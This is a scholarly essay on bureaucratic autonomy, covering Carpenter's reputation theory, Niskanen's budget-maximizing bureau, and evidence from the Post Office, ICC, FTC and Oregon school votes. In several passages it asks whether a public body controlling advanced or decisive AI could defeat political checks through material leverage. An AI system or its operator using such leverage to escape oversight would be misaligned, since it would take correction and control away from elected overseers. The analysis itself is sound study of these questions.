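# Reputation, budgets and control of advanced AI as sources of bureaucratic independence

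## What it means for a public body to be independent of politicians

Unelected officials run the public agencies that do most of the daily work of government. Elected politicians create these agencies, choose their heads and approve their budgets, and are supposed to stay in charge of them. Yet some agencies have followed their own policies for years, and presidents and legislators who disliked those policies let them stand. Political scientists call this bureaucratic autonomy. Much of the research on it comes from the United States, where the president and Congress share control over the agencies.

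Two explanations of bureaucratic independence have shaped the field. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter traces it to an agency's reputation and the coalition of supporters behind it. The economist William Niskanen traced it to a bureau's monopoly over a service and over the knowledge of what that service costs. A public body that built or ran very advanced AI, as some have proposed, might be hard to control for another reason, which is that politicians could neither match the AI nor do without it. Whether that would be a new kind of independence depends on what the older kinds consist of.

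### Autonomy, discretion and formal independence

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) briefly defines autonomy as officials acting on their own wishes while politicians and organized interests defer to them, even though those groups would have preferred a different action or none. The book's longer definition adds that this pattern must last, that elected authorities, interest groups and courts will not reverse it, and that the agency's preferences must differ from everyone else's.

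Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, accept much of Carpenter's definition but object to two parts of it. First, if an agency's preferences must differ from those of politicians, an agency loses its autonomy when it persuades politicians to share its view. They require only that officials form their goals through a process that could have produced different ones. Second, Carpenter includes reputation and supporting coalitions in the definition, which they see as conditions that helped particular American agencies become autonomous rather than part of what autonomy means. This matters for any comparison with AI, because if autonomy required public esteem by definition, a body that politicians obeyed out of fear could not count as autonomous, however freely it acted.

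Caughey and colleagues define independence as a matter of degree, with two requirements. The agency's staff must form and share goals that outsiders did not simply hand to them. The agency must also have the capacity to carry out those goals, which means that it has enough resources and that nobody outside can block an action beforehand, reverse it afterwards or punish the agency for it. An agency that is free of Congress's control but serves an interest group instead would not rank high.

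To compare very different public bodies, it is enough to define autonomy more simply, as a body's ability to act on its own wishes when politicians would prefer otherwise. A body can have this ability even when it agrees with everyone, but outsiders can see it only when the body and politicians are in conflict.

Discretion, the room for choice that politicians give an agency along with a task, is different from independence. In 1902 Congress gave the Interior Department more than $100 million to spend at its discretion on developing dry land in the West. Ten years later the department's Reclamation Service had squandered the funds, and Congress put every project under outside review and tight spending control. Carpenter ranks the department as perhaps the most politically feeble agency in American government before the New Deal.

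Formal independence is protection written into law, such as fixed terms or limits on dismissal. Waterman and Wood's *What Do We Do With Applied Research?* describes an agency with strong formal independence, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Congress founded the ICC in 1887 to regulate railroads, and soon made it independent to limit the president's influence. Presidents could appoint its members but not remove them, and until 1969 they could not choose the chairman. Yet in 1981 Ronald Reagan changed the commission's policy within about a month by appointing a new chairman. Conversely, Caughey and colleagues note that an agency with little formal independence may have a great deal of autonomy in practice.

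### Principals and agents

Most formal models of the subject start with a politician, the principal, who delegates a task to an agency, the agent. The agency has its own aims and knows more about the work than the politician does. In these models, autonomy is how far the agency can move policy away from what its principals want before they stop or punish it.

American agencies have several principals. Congress and the president both have a constitutional claim over the bureaucracy, and they often compete for control (Clinton, Lewis and Selin 2014). This competition gives an agency room to choose policy, as an invented example shows. Suppose policies run from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (very strict). The House prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8, and each likes a policy better the closer it is to that number. The agency chooses 6. The president would veto a law that set policy lower,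 and the House would not pass one that set it higher, so the policy stays at 6. Leaving aside veto overrides, the same is true of any policy from 3 to 8, a range scholars call the zone of acceptance. If voters then elect a president who prefers 4, the zone shrinks to 3 to 5, and all three can agree on a law that moves policy back into it.

Carpenter thinks the framework leaves out the most important part, which is how agencies influence politicians. In the example, the numbers 3, 5 and 8 stay fixed whatever the agency does, but in his cases officials changed them by winning over voters and groups whom legislators had to please. Most of the models also begin with politicians designing the arrangement from scratch, whereas an agency that already exists when Congress takes up a new policy can influence the terms on which it receives the task.

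### The five political checks

Politicians and judges in the United States have five main ways to control an agency. Each works only if certain people act and something else then happens, usually inside the agency.

| Check | Who must act | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The president names a new head, and the Senate confirms the choice for most senior posts. The president dismisses alone, unless a statute limits dismissal. | Staff must take orders from the new head. |
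| Budgets | Both chambers of Congress pass a spending bill, and the president signs it. | The agency must need the money. |
| Legislation and reorganization | Both chambers and the president agree, or two thirds of each chamber override a veto. | Officials must carry out the new law. |
| Oversight | A committee chair calls a hearing or demands documents. | Officials must answer truthfully, and some other check must back the committee up. |
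| Courts | Someone with a legal right to sue brings a case, and judges rule. | Officials must obey the judgment. |

The number of people who must agree varies greatly from row to row. In the invented example, no law could shift the agency from 6, because either the House or the president would refuse. But the president could still replace the agency's head with someone who prefers 8, without the House's consent. The courts' power over agencies depends partly on the courts' own doctrine. From 1984, American judges gave agencies considerable room to interpret unclear statutes, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

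In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two forms of legislative oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators and their staff pick some part of an agency's work and examine it for problems, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens, companies and interest groups the means to see what an agency is doing, to object and to sue, and legislators step in when somebody complains. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because the people who complain do most of the work of finding problems, and members of Congress earn gratitude by fixing grievances that voters actually have.

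MacDonald (2023) read transcripts of hearings by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce from 1969 to 2018 and found that its oversight of officials fell substantially from the late 1980s, as the committee increasingly used such hearings to discuss policy instead. This decline matters less if outsiders alert Congress when an agency goes wrong. But outsiders are least likely to recognize a problem where an agency's work is secret or where only its own staff understand it.

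### Evidence that the checks move agencies

Political control is hard to measure because a lack of visible conflict can mean either that an agency obeys or that nobody can control it. Congress has no reason to hold hearings, cut budgets or overturn decisions when an agency always obeys, but it might also do none of these things because politicians have given up trying to control the agency.

In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, Weingast and Moran (1983) tried to avoid this problem by studying the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces laws against unfair business practices. In the late 1970s many people saw it as the prime example of a runaway agency. It had tried to curb advertising aimed at children, brought antitrust suits against the largest oil and cereal companies, and investigated used-car dealers and undertakers. In 1979 senators attacked it in public hearings,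 and over the next two years Congress halted its most controversial projects.

Weingast and Moran present their main results for general readers in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*. To measure what the FTC's overseers wanted, they used the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gave senators for their votes. These scores alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. They then compared the scores of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC with the mix of cases the commission brought from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law then in favour, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protects small businesses.

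On this reading, the FTC had never escaped Congress's control. Most of the rules that drew criticism in 1979 had begun in Congress or under pressure from it, and as late as 1977 legislators were scolding the commission for moving too slowly. But the subcommittee's membership had changed, and the new members punished the commission for doing what their predecessors had asked. After the 1976 election, only two of the six members had sat on the subcommittee before. Between 1977 and 1979 the subcommittee's average score fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38.

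The statistical estimates stop in 1976, so they do not cover the turnover itself, and what followed fits the theory a little awkwardly. If the threat of punishment was enough to control the FTC, Congress should not have needed to punish it. Weingast and Moran attribute the delay to cases already under way and perhaps to a stubborn chairman, a former chief of staff of the Senate committee.

Terry Moe, another political scientist, attacked the study in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of notes by anonymous graduate students with no guarantee of accuracy, he argued that the study had left out the president. Richard Nixon appointed two chairmen in a row who dismissed the political hangers-on and turned a passive commission into an activist one, and Congress mostly went along. Moe also thought the statistical results were spurious, and he doubted that Congress's tools for controlling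 agencies were suited to the purpose. Cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly, for instance, makes the problem worse. If he was right, Congress controlled the FTC much less than Weingast and Moran believed, but the commission still wasn't autonomous, since it changed direction when a president changed its leadership.

Wood and Waterman (1991), in *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, tracked the output of seven federal agencies and looked for changes after politicians used one of their tools for controlling them in the last years of the Carter administration and the first years of Reagan's. All seven agencies responded. Appointments mattered more than budgets, legislation, signals from Congress or reorganizations.

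The same two authors worked through the ICC in more detail in their article on applied research. By this time the commission also licensed trucking firms, and Waterman and Wood counted the operating certificates that it issued each month from January 1980 to October 1990. Before July 1980 it issued about 1,000 a month. In that month President Carter signed a law that made it much easier to enter the business, and over the following year the monthly figure ranged from just over 2,000 to about 6,000. (They describe the jump as about 300%. Their estimated coefficient of 1.15 on the logarithm of the count implies a new level about 3.2 times the old one.)

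On June 16, 1981, Reagan appointed Reese Taylor as chairman. Taylor had a reputation for close ties to the Teamsters, the truckers' union, which opposed the new competition. Certificates fell by 28% in the month after the appointment and kept falling until they settled about 66% below the level the new law had produced. The decline was abrupt and began with Taylor, whereas the market saturation that administration officials blamed should have caused a gradual decline. Waterman and Wood also considered a budget cut and a sudden economic shock, and ruled out both.

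In this case the president gained control of the commission and Congress lost it, which is evidence that formal independence does not protect a public body from presidents. The case also shows how little oversight can achieve on its own. At Taylor's confirmation hearing, a senator warned him that the committee would watch closely whether he carried out the law. After five years of hearings, the committees still could not establish whether Taylor or the market had caused the fall. They met only occasionally, relied on the commission and other interested parties for information, and had no settled way to judge between rival explanations.

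Wood and Waterman concluded that elected institutions can control the bureaucracy and that researchers should now study what helps or limits that control. According to *Testing the theoretical determinants of political control*, a later study with data on more than 1,000 public organizations, researchers then made little progress on that question. There is therefore fairly good evidence that political checks change what ordinary agencies do, but much less about what would stop those checks from working.

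### Reputational and material leverage

An agency can escape the checks on it if the people who could use them decide that doing so isn't worth the consequences. Carpenter means this when he writes that autonomy "lies less in fiat than in leverage".

His own examples, chiefly the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture in the early twentieth century, rest on organizational reputation, which is what an agency's audiences believe about its abilities, intentions, history and mission. An agency has reputational leverage when it can resist politicians because its supporters would punish them for overruling it. A body has material leverage when it can resist politicians because it holds something they need or fear, whatever its reputation. The strength of material leverage depends on the fallback, meaning what politicians or voters still have if they reject the body's offer or if the body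 stops work.

In practice, reputational and material leverage mix. Carpenter himself says that an autonomous agency must offer services found nowhere else in the country's political system, and Caughey and colleagues list a vital service and the lack of a workable alternative among the reasons legislators hesitate to punish an agency. A rough test is to imagine that public esteem for the body collapsed. If politicians could then overrule it with few consequences, its leverage was reputational. If they would still hold back for fear of a power cut or a leaked secret, at least part of its leverage was material.

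When a public body's supporters write to their senators, politicians become reluctant to use a check against it. A body with material leverage may have the same effect, but it may also be able to defeat a check that politicians have already used, by refusing to do what the right-hand column of the table requires.

Advanced AI is a possible source of material leverage. A trained AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called model weights. People can copy, steal or delete the weights like any computer file, but whoever holds a copy needs enough computers and some skilled operators to run the model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. Several writers have proposed an AGI authority, a national or international public body that would itself build or operate such AI.

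Decisive AI capability means AI so far ahead of what others have that its operator could prevail over them in a political, economic or military contest. It depends on a lead over others, so if a dozen governments and companies all had AGI of similar quality, none of them would have it. But a system well short of AGI might be decisive in one kind of contest, such as breaking into an opponent's computer networks.

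To find where any public body's power to resist politicians came from, it helps to ask what the body held, whether politicians could get the same thing elsewhere or take it away, and what happened when they tried. The ICC held a licensing power that Congress had given it and that any new chairman could use differently. When a president tried to change how it was used, the number of licences fell by more than a quarter in a month.

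## The US Post Office and Department of Agriculture: independence built on reputation

The best-known examples of independent American agencies are the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture in the early twentieth century. Neither had the legal protection that Congress gave the ICC, and a president could dismiss the postmaster general or the secretary of agriculture at will. Carpenter argues that both departments still got policies adopted despite opposition from powerful politicians, while the Interior Department, which had more money and land to hand out, did not.

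### From reputation to independence

Carpenter's explanation starts with officials who have aims of their own. For most of the nineteenth century, federal employees owed their jobs to a party, so they had little reason to want anything that the party didn't. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace this patronage with hiring on merit. Carpenter thinks the reform was not enough by itself, because an official who has passed an examination may still do whatever a congressional committee or an industry asks. Agencies developed distinct aims one by one, often because they recruited through their own networks.

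The officials must also be able to carry out their aims, which the ICC of the 1910s and 1920s could not do. In 1913 Congress told it to value the property of the country's railroads and expected the work to take ten years, but the commission did not produce its first crude estimates until 1933. In 1920 Congress asked it to plan railroad mergers, and from 1926 to 1928 the commission appealed every year to be relieved of the task.

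If an agency has this ability, outsiders may come to believe that it provides something they can't get elsewhere. This reputation needs some basis in fact. Carpenter also requires that the believers come from different parties, classes and regions. An agency whose supporters all belong to one party has little protection when the other party wins, and its supporters' party can tell it what to do. But if ranchers, women's clubs and scientists all support a bureau, no party leader can make them all withdraw their support.

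At that point a politician who overrules the agency risks losing votes in several groups at once, and many politicians will defer to it. Carpenter mostly credits middle-level officials, rather than department heads, with building such coalitions. These officials usually began with a small experimental programme, won over the people who used it, and then asked Congress for more.

### Rural free delivery

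In 1890 about 41 million Americans, 65% of the population, lived in the countryside. City residents had received daily mail at home since 1863, but a farmer five miles from a post office needed about three and a half hours to walk there and back. The post office was usually a counter in a general store, with the storekeeper as postmaster. *Rural Free Delivery* (Wells 2025) describes how members of Congress handed out these jobs and expected political work in return. The roughly 77,000 such postmasters made most of their money from customers who came into the store for their mail.

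John Wanamaker, a department-store owner who became postmaster general in 1889, wanted carriers to deliver mail to farms. He thought it made more sense for one person to bring the mail than for 50 households to travel into town. Delivery would also reduce the power of local postmasters. He met with farmers' organizations such as the National Grange and published essays urging farmers to petition Congress.

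Congress gave Postmaster General John Wanamaker $10,000 for an experiment in 1891. By April 1892 he could report that revenue had risen at 40 of the 46 post offices taking part, and newspapers around the country printed the figures. He then asked for $6 million, and Congress gave him another $10,000. His successor, Wilson Bissell, declined to run the new trial and said that a real service would need at least $20 million. That figure was guesswork, according to NALC's *Rural delivery*, an article in the letter carriers' union magazine. The next postmaster general agreed to try if Congress found more money. Congress appropriated $40,000, and on October 1, 1896, carriers started work on five routes in the postmaster general's home state of West Virginia.

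August Machen, who ran free delivery inside the department, expanded the service. In 1898 he announced that a community had to petition for a route, and the petition went through its member of Congress. In 1899 he ran a year-long trial across Carroll County, Maryland. The department closed 63 of the county's 94 post offices, ended 33 contracts with private couriers, and used four postal wagons and 26 carriers instead. Postal revenue in the county rose by 23%, and the net cost was $236. Wells thinks the service's expansion was probably inevitable after this result. Congress made the programme permanent in 1902, and the number of routes grew from 1,259 in 1900 to 39,277 by 1908.

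Congress gave up a good deal of patronage in the process. The department would not keep both a post office and a rural route that duplicated it, so members had to choose between a popular service and local allies. One congressman worried that he could not "outlive the resentment" of postmasters who lost their income. By 1920 carriers with civil-service protection had replaced almost half of the old political appointees.

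The Carroll County figures did not hold nationally. The routes cost far more than the extra revenue they brought in, and the department's deficit jumped in the years after 1902 and again in 1908. The service's reputation for paying its way was therefore much better than its finances justified. This is a problem for a theory in which reputations rest on real capacity, though farmers judged the service mostly by whether the mail came.

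### Savings banks, parcels and obscenity

The department next moved into business that private firms regarded as theirs. After the banking panic of 1907, postal officials proposed savings accounts at post offices, presenting them as a way to encourage thrift among poorer people. Many European immigrants distrusted private banks, so they were likely customers. Bankers' associations tried to limit the department's discretion over the scheme, but Carpenter describes how officials defeated them by joining with welfare reformers, journalists and farmers' groups. Congress passed the law in 1910, and nearly every post office that sold money orders began to take deposits.

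Parcel post took longer. For a decade, retail associations argued that the department was badly equipped to carry packages and that the service would only increase its deficit. The deficit was gone by 1911. Wells, following Carpenter, attributes this mainly to savings on city mail. In 1912 Congress authorized the service and gave the postmaster general more control over package prices than any predecessor had held. By 1913 the department was taking a good deal of business from private carriers.

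The Post Office also policed morals. Its officials had promoted the 1873 law against sending obscene material by mail, and Anthony Comstock, who enforced it, had the support of prohibitionists, wealthy members of anti-vice societies and doctors opposed to abortion. After 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress wanted the department to use these powers against their political opponents, but according to Carpenter, postal officials openly refused.

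The department's reputation had limits. Kielbowicz (2000), in *Postal Enterprise*, notes that Populists and Progressives, the main reform movements of the period, campaigned together for postal savings, parcel post, and a government telegraph and telephone. By 1912 they had the first two. They never got a permanent postal telegraph, even though Wanamaker had argued for public ownership of the wires and the reformers wanted the same department to run all three. According to Carpenter (2000), in *State Building through Reputation Building*, the department managed a national telegraph system only during the world war.

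### The forests and the food law

Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the Department of Agriculture, wanted charge of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Interior Department. He planned to restrict grazing and make loggers, miners and ranchers pay to use the land. Joseph Cannon, a leading Republican who became Speaker of the House, attacked the idea on the House floor in 1903, calling Pinchot's bureau "a cheat and a fraud", and a majority voted with him.

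Over the next two years Pinchot publicized his bureau's work and persuaded much of the press that nobody else in the country understood forestry as well. He also won support from groups with little in common, including the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Sierra Club, the National Board of Trade and organizations of western ranchers. Several members of the House committee on public lands who had applauded Cannon's speech changed sides, and in 1905 Congress transferred the forests.

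Pinchot then imposed fees that the act did not mention. Western Republicans complained that he was making law by himself, and one politician objected to his bureau's "publicity machine", which mailed more than nine million circulars a year. Congress and the president could still restrain him. In 1907 Congress took away the president's power to create new forest reserves in six western states, and in 1910 President Taft dismissed Pinchot for insubordination. Carpenter's claim that Congress could do little except watch is therefore too strong, although the Forest Service kept the forests and went on charging for their use.

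Harvey Wiley, who ran the Bureau of Chemistry in the same department, campaigned for about twenty years for a national law against adulterated food and drugs. Republican Congresses rejected his bill in the late 1890s and early 1900s. By 1905 he was a household name, and more than 100 organizations supported him, including the American Medical Association, the Grange and the Women's Christian Temperance Union. He and his colleagues wrote the act that Congress passed in 1906, and his supporters later defeated attempts to narrow the department's powers under it. The Food and Drug Administration grew out of this law.

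### Why the Reclamation Service failed

The Interior Department seemed to have better prospects than either of its rivals. It managed the public lands and paid pensions to Civil War veterans, so people of every class and every state benefited from it. But the pensions tied it to congressional Republicans and to the Grand Army of the Republic, the main veterans' organization. When officials proposed to centralize the pension system, Congress ignored them. The pensions were popular, but few of the people who liked them gave the department credit for how it ran them.

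Irrigating the West gave the department a chance to do work recognizably its own, but the Reclamation Service squandered its money and lost control of its spending, as described in the previous section. Under the law of 1902, settlers were to repay the cost of the irrigation works from what they grew. Many could not, so the farmers who should have defended the service were in debt to it.

The size of the first step may also have mattered. The Post Office tried free delivery with $10,000, and few people would have noticed if the trial had gone badly. The Reclamation Service started with more than $100 million, before anyone had reason to believe it could do the job. It had wide legal discretion and a large budget, but when its projects disappointed, nobody important suffered for taking both away.

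Carpenter uses the comparison to rule out some simpler explanations. Agriculture was one of the smallest departments, so size does not explain its success. Scientific expertise doesn't explain the pattern either, because postal officials also succeeded and had few scientific credentials. Rural support should have helped Interior, which was strong in the West, but Interior did not gain similar independence. The comparison covers only three departments. It leaves out the military and the State Department because the Constitution gives presidents more authority over foreign policy, so it does not test the theory on an agency that holds weapons.

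### The four facets of reputation

An agency may have a good name in one respect and a bad one in another. In a 2012 article, Carpenter and the political scientist George Krause divided reputation into four facets:

- **Performance:** whether the agency gets its job done, and does so efficiently.
- **Morality:** whether it is honest and humane, and protects the people it is supposed to serve.
- **Procedure:** whether it follows accepted rules in reaching a decision, even if the decision is a poor one.
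- **Technical skill:** whether its staff have the expertise that the work requires, which is a separate matter from how the work turns out.

An agency's audiences care about different things, so an agency that improves its standing with one may lose standing with another. For example, to persuade Congress to keep paying for rural mail routes, the Post Office needed routes that brought in money. Officials assumed that people who could read would send and receive more mail, so they refused petitions from districts with low literacy. This improved the Post Office's performance as Congress measured it, but it denied a public service to some of the most isolated people in the country. Petitioners understood the rule, and residents of Hardin County, Iowa, claimed that their county had the lowest illiteracy in the nation.

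Pinchot's expertise likewise did not protect him from objections about procedure. His supporters saw the grazing fees as competent management by people who understood forests. His opponents could not easily dispute his knowledge of forestry, so they argued that he had no right to set the fees.

### Was the Post Office serving Congress?

The political scientist Samuel Kernell objected in 2001 that Carpenter had mistaken delegation for autonomy. In his view, Congress wanted rural free delivery, let the Post Office work out the details, and was pleased with the result.

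Part of his case is that the programme started outside the Post Office and that Congress pushed it onto a reluctant department. A farm journalist named John Stahl had campaigned for rural delivery since the late 1870s, and a national farmers' congress endorsed it in 1889, two years before Wanamaker took it up. When Congress rebuffed Wanamaker after his successful experiment, the House had just passed to the Democrats, who had no wish to help a prominent Republican. In 1893 Tom Watson, a Populist congressman from Georgia, obtained the money for delivery to farms. Congress then increased the sum twice, to $20,000 and to $40,000, while two postmasters general resisted.

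Kernell's other evidence is where the routes went. He and Michael McDonald had estimated how many routes a congressional district received between 1895 and 1898, given its recent electoral history. These are their estimates for districts where the last election was almost a tie:

| Who held the seat | Estimated rural routes |
|---|---|
| Republican who had just taken it from a Democrat or Populist, running again | 17 |
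| Republican who had just taken it from a Democrat or Populist, not running again | 9 |
| Republican in a seat the party already held, running again | 8 |
| Democrat in a seat the party already held | 4 |
| Democrat who had just taken it from a Republican | 2 |

A Republican Party trying to keep its majority would have cared very much whether a congressman planned to run again, while postal officials trying only to build an efficient service would have had no reason to care. Members also wrote to Machen directly. In 1902 Charles Landis of Indiana told him that a late start to one service would lose Landis hundreds of votes. The same pattern appeared across states. Wells reports that Republican Kansas ended up with over 1,000 more routes than Democratic South Carolina.

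Kernell interpreted the petition rule the same way. Carpenter had called it a brilliant stratagem for flooding Congress with demands it could not refuse. But the rule also suited Congress, since members could take credit for every new route and blame the department for every refusal. Closing post offices had a similar effect, because the dismissed postmasters directed their anger at the department.

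*The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2001) disputed Kernell's chronology. It argued that farmers' petitions began in earnest after Wanamaker appealed for them in 1891, then rose and fell rather than arriving steadily throughout the decade, and multiplied only when Machen made them a condition for routes in 1898. It also argued that the House chose the $10,000 figure, which Kernell had taken for Wanamaker's first request, and that Wanamaker had named no figure. After the experiment Wanamaker asked for $6 million, but Congress would not provide it. Bissell then refused to pursue a programme that Congress had funded so poorly.

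Carpenter supported his complaint that formal models overlook existing agencies by noting that 79% of Congress's delegations to agencies between 1947 and 1992 went to them. He also denied that autonomous officials stay out of politics. They build coalitions, and a postal official who wants votes for his programme has good reason to please the members of Congress who cast them.

This last argument can account for the evidence on routes, but it makes the theory hard to test. If officials who serve the majority party are building a coalition, and officials who resist it are showing their independence, almost any pattern of routes would fit. Kernell's argument also finds support in Carpenter's own notes, which attribute the flat spending on rural delivery from 1908 to 1912 to Republicans having all the routes they wanted, and the later increase to Democrats feeling they were owed some.

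After 1897 the department and the Republicans who ran Congress hardly disagreed about rural delivery, so those years are a poor test of autonomy. The department and Congress had disagreed twice before that. Wanamaker asked for $6 million and Congress gave him $10,000. Then Bissell refused to spend what Congress had offered, which delayed the programme until his successor accepted a larger sum. Rural free delivery is therefore good evidence that postal officials shaped a major programme, but not that they could have carried it out against the wishes of Congress. Kielbowicz takes a position between the two sides, arguing that Congress could control nearly everything the Post Office did whenever it cared to, but that the department could partly engineer Congress's approval because it held much of the relevant information and expertise.

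Carpenter's theory does better where officials had open opponents. Pinchot beat the Speaker of the House, though with help from Roosevelt, his friend and ally, which the theory tends to play down. A sympathetic president can veto any law that would undo an agency's policy, and this alone might explain why the grazing fees survived until Roosevelt left office in 1909. But a veto could not have transferred the forests, because that required a majority in a House that had sided with Cannon two years before. Pinchot's coalition is the best available explanation of how he got one. The officials' refusal to pursue Roosevelt's opponents through the mails is stronger evidence in one respect, because the president was among the politicians they defied.

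### Voters who can change their minds

In all these cases, when officials got their way, it was because politicians feared voters and organized groups. The politicians may have misjudged what those voters would do. *Delivering the Vote* (Perlman and Sprick Schuster, 2016) found that communities with more rural delivery routes spread their votes across more parties, but found no evidence of a change in turnout. Representatives moved towards the views of their rural constituents, including support for temperance and for limits on immigration. These effects appeared only in counties with newspapers, which suggests that they came from the news the carriers brought. Republicans who fought for routes to secure their seats were funding a service that, in many places, made voters harder to keep. Members of Congress still wanted routes because they believed routes won votes.

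An agency's reputation gives it leverage only while supporters admire what it does. If they stop and politicians notice, politicians can easily use the ordinary checks on the agency again. The Reclamation Service lost control of its spending this way. Even an agency with a good reputation has to wait until enough people care about what it wants.

Politicians could also refuse these agencies without causing a disaster. Farmers could have kept walking to town for their mail, private companies could have kept carrying parcels, and the Interior Department could have kept the forests. Congress could make a popular bureau wait as long as members thought voters would tolerate the delay, which was about twenty years for Wiley's food and drug law.

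## Oregon school budgets: testing the budget-maximizing bureau

William Niskanen's theory concerns a bureau whose sponsor (the legislature or whoever else pays for it) cannot buy the bureau's service elsewhere and does not know what that service costs. Unlike the Post Office, such a bureau doesn't need voters to admire it.

Economists tested part of this theory in Oregon, where many school districts had to ask voters for money every year and a vote against the budget could close the schools.

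### Niskanen's model

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumes that officials try to get the largest total budget they can, because their salaries, power, patronage and public reputation all grow with it. He also assumes that a bureau offers its sponsor a set amount of work for a set budget, all or nothing, instead of selling its output by the unit. Niskanen, who was then at the Institute for Defense Analyses, gave the Department of Defense as an example of a pure bureau.

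He expanded the theory into a book in 1971. The algebra here uses the notation of *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe 1983), which is simpler than the original article's. The sponsor is willing to pay at most B = aQ − bQ² for Q units of output, where *a* is roughly the value of the first unit and *b* determines how quickly additional units lose value. The lowest possible cost of producing Q units is cQ + dQ², which only the bureau knows.

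The sponsor will accept any offer that leaves it no worse off than having nothing, so the bureau can ask for everything the sponsor is willing to pay. But it must be able to deliver what it promises, so the budget has to cover the cost. As long as more output brings in a larger budget, the bureau keeps expanding until the two are equal:

aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ²

Dividing both sides by Q and rearranging gives the bureau's output:

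Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

The efficient output is the one that maximizes value minus cost, which is (a − c)Q − (b + d)Q². This difference is a parabola that equals zero at Q = 0 and again at the output the bureau chooses, so it peaks halfway between them, at Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d). The bureau therefore produces twice the efficient amount.

For example, let a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1. The efficient output is 15 units, which are worth 1,275 to the sponsor and cost 825, for a surplus of 450. The bureau instead produces 30 units for a budget of 2,100, which equals both their value and their cost, so the sponsor gains nothing. The last unit is worth about 40 and costs about 100. The bureau produces too many units, but an auditor would find no waste because it produces them as cheaply as possible.

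Lower costs can increase what the sponsor pays. Suppose a new technology halves the cost of any given output, to 20Q + 0.5Q². The bureau could now cover its costs up to about 53 units, but it stops at 50, where the sponsor will pay 2,500, the most it would pay for any amount. That is 400 more than the sponsor paid before the technology arrived. Producing 50 units costs only 2,250, so the bureau has 250 left over for unnecessary staff or anything else it likes. Niskanen expected a bureau in this position to have no reason to reveal its lowest possible cost, or even to find out what it was.

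Economists had usually worried that monopolies produce too little, because a private monopolist restricts output to keep its price high. A bureau instead produces too much, because it uses the surplus on its most valuable work to pay for work that isn't worth its cost. In Niskanen's numerical example, a private monopoly would supply 50 units, a competitive industry 100, and a bureau about 167.

### Why a worse fallback helps the bureau

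In Niskanen's model, a sponsor that rejects the bureau's offer gets nothing. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied what happens when the law provides a fallback instead. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a level of spending, and voters choose between that proposal and the fallback, which the official can't change. Nobody else can put a proposal on the ballot.

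Voters will accept spending above the level they want, provided the proposal is still better for them than the fallback. A bad fallback makes them willing to accept more. The same numbers as before illustrate this, if a single sponsor stands in for the voters:

| If the sponsor refuses | Largest output the bureau can get accepted | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| It gets 15 units at cost | 15 | 825 |
| It gets 10 units at cost | 20 | 1,200 |
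| It gets nothing | 30 | 2,100 |
| It gets nothing and suffers a further loss of 800 | 40 | 3,200 |

In the second row, either 10 or 20 units at cost would give the sponsor a surplus of 400, so it will accept at most 20. In the last row, the sponsor accepts a package that costs 800 more than it is worth, because refusing would be just as bad.

Romer and Rosenthal proved the general result for majority votes. The median voter is the one in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend. If the fallback is below the spending this voter wants, lowering it either increases the budget the official can get or leaves that budget unchanged. If the fallback is above that level, the official can do no better than keep it.

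Requiring voters' consent for any tax can lead to higher school spending, even though it seems like the strictest possible control. If schools would close without the tax, the rule gives the school board its strongest argument for a large budget. Most voters may be better off when the board can levy a moderate tax without asking them.

### The Oregon referendums

Oregon's constitution allowed each school district to raise a base amount without a vote. Romer and Rosenthal describe this base, with some simplification, as reflecting the district's spending in 1916, plus 6% growth a year since then. The base varied widely between districts, and neither current spending nor the current board could change it. In many districts it was too small to run the schools. If voters rejected everything the board proposed, the district had to operate on the base alone, and some schools closed for months.

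Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 districts that held votes for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated each district's expected spending from its residents' incomes, the cost to them in tax and the number of pupils per family, then tested whether the fallback had an additional effect. The average first proposal was $957 per pupil.

Ladha and colleagues found a break in the data at a fallback of about $211 per pupil. Boards with a fallback just below this level proposed 14.3% more than boards just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%. They interpret $211 as the point below which a district could not open its schools, so voters faced the same threat of closure at any lower fallback. But they inferred this point from the spending figures and did not measure what it cost to keep a school open. It is less than a quarter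 of the average proposal, so a district slightly above it probably could not have run its schools normally either.

Above $211, proposals rose by about 1.8% for each 10% increase in the fallback. The simplest version of the theory predicts that they would fall, at least until the fallback reaches what the median voter wants. This doesn't refute the theory, which allows either result when officials are unsure who will turn out to vote. The Oregon evidence is therefore good support for the narrower claim that officials can get more money when the alternative is closed schools.

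The threat depended partly on a misunderstanding. Districts also received state aid averaging $229 per pupil, but voters approved local taxes as though those taxes had to pay for everything. The boards spent the aid on top, which raised proposed spending by about 30%. If voters had counted the aid as part of the fallback, nearly every district would have been above the $211 mark. This kind of leverage is material, because voters needed the schools whatever they thought of the board, but its strength depended on what they believed would happen if they voted no.

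The voting results also partly fit the theory. A board that knew exactly what voters would accept would ask for so much that its budget barely passed, and the average first proposal won 53.5% of the vote. According to the estimates, asking for $50 too much per pupil would reduce the yes vote in a typical district to 44.6%.

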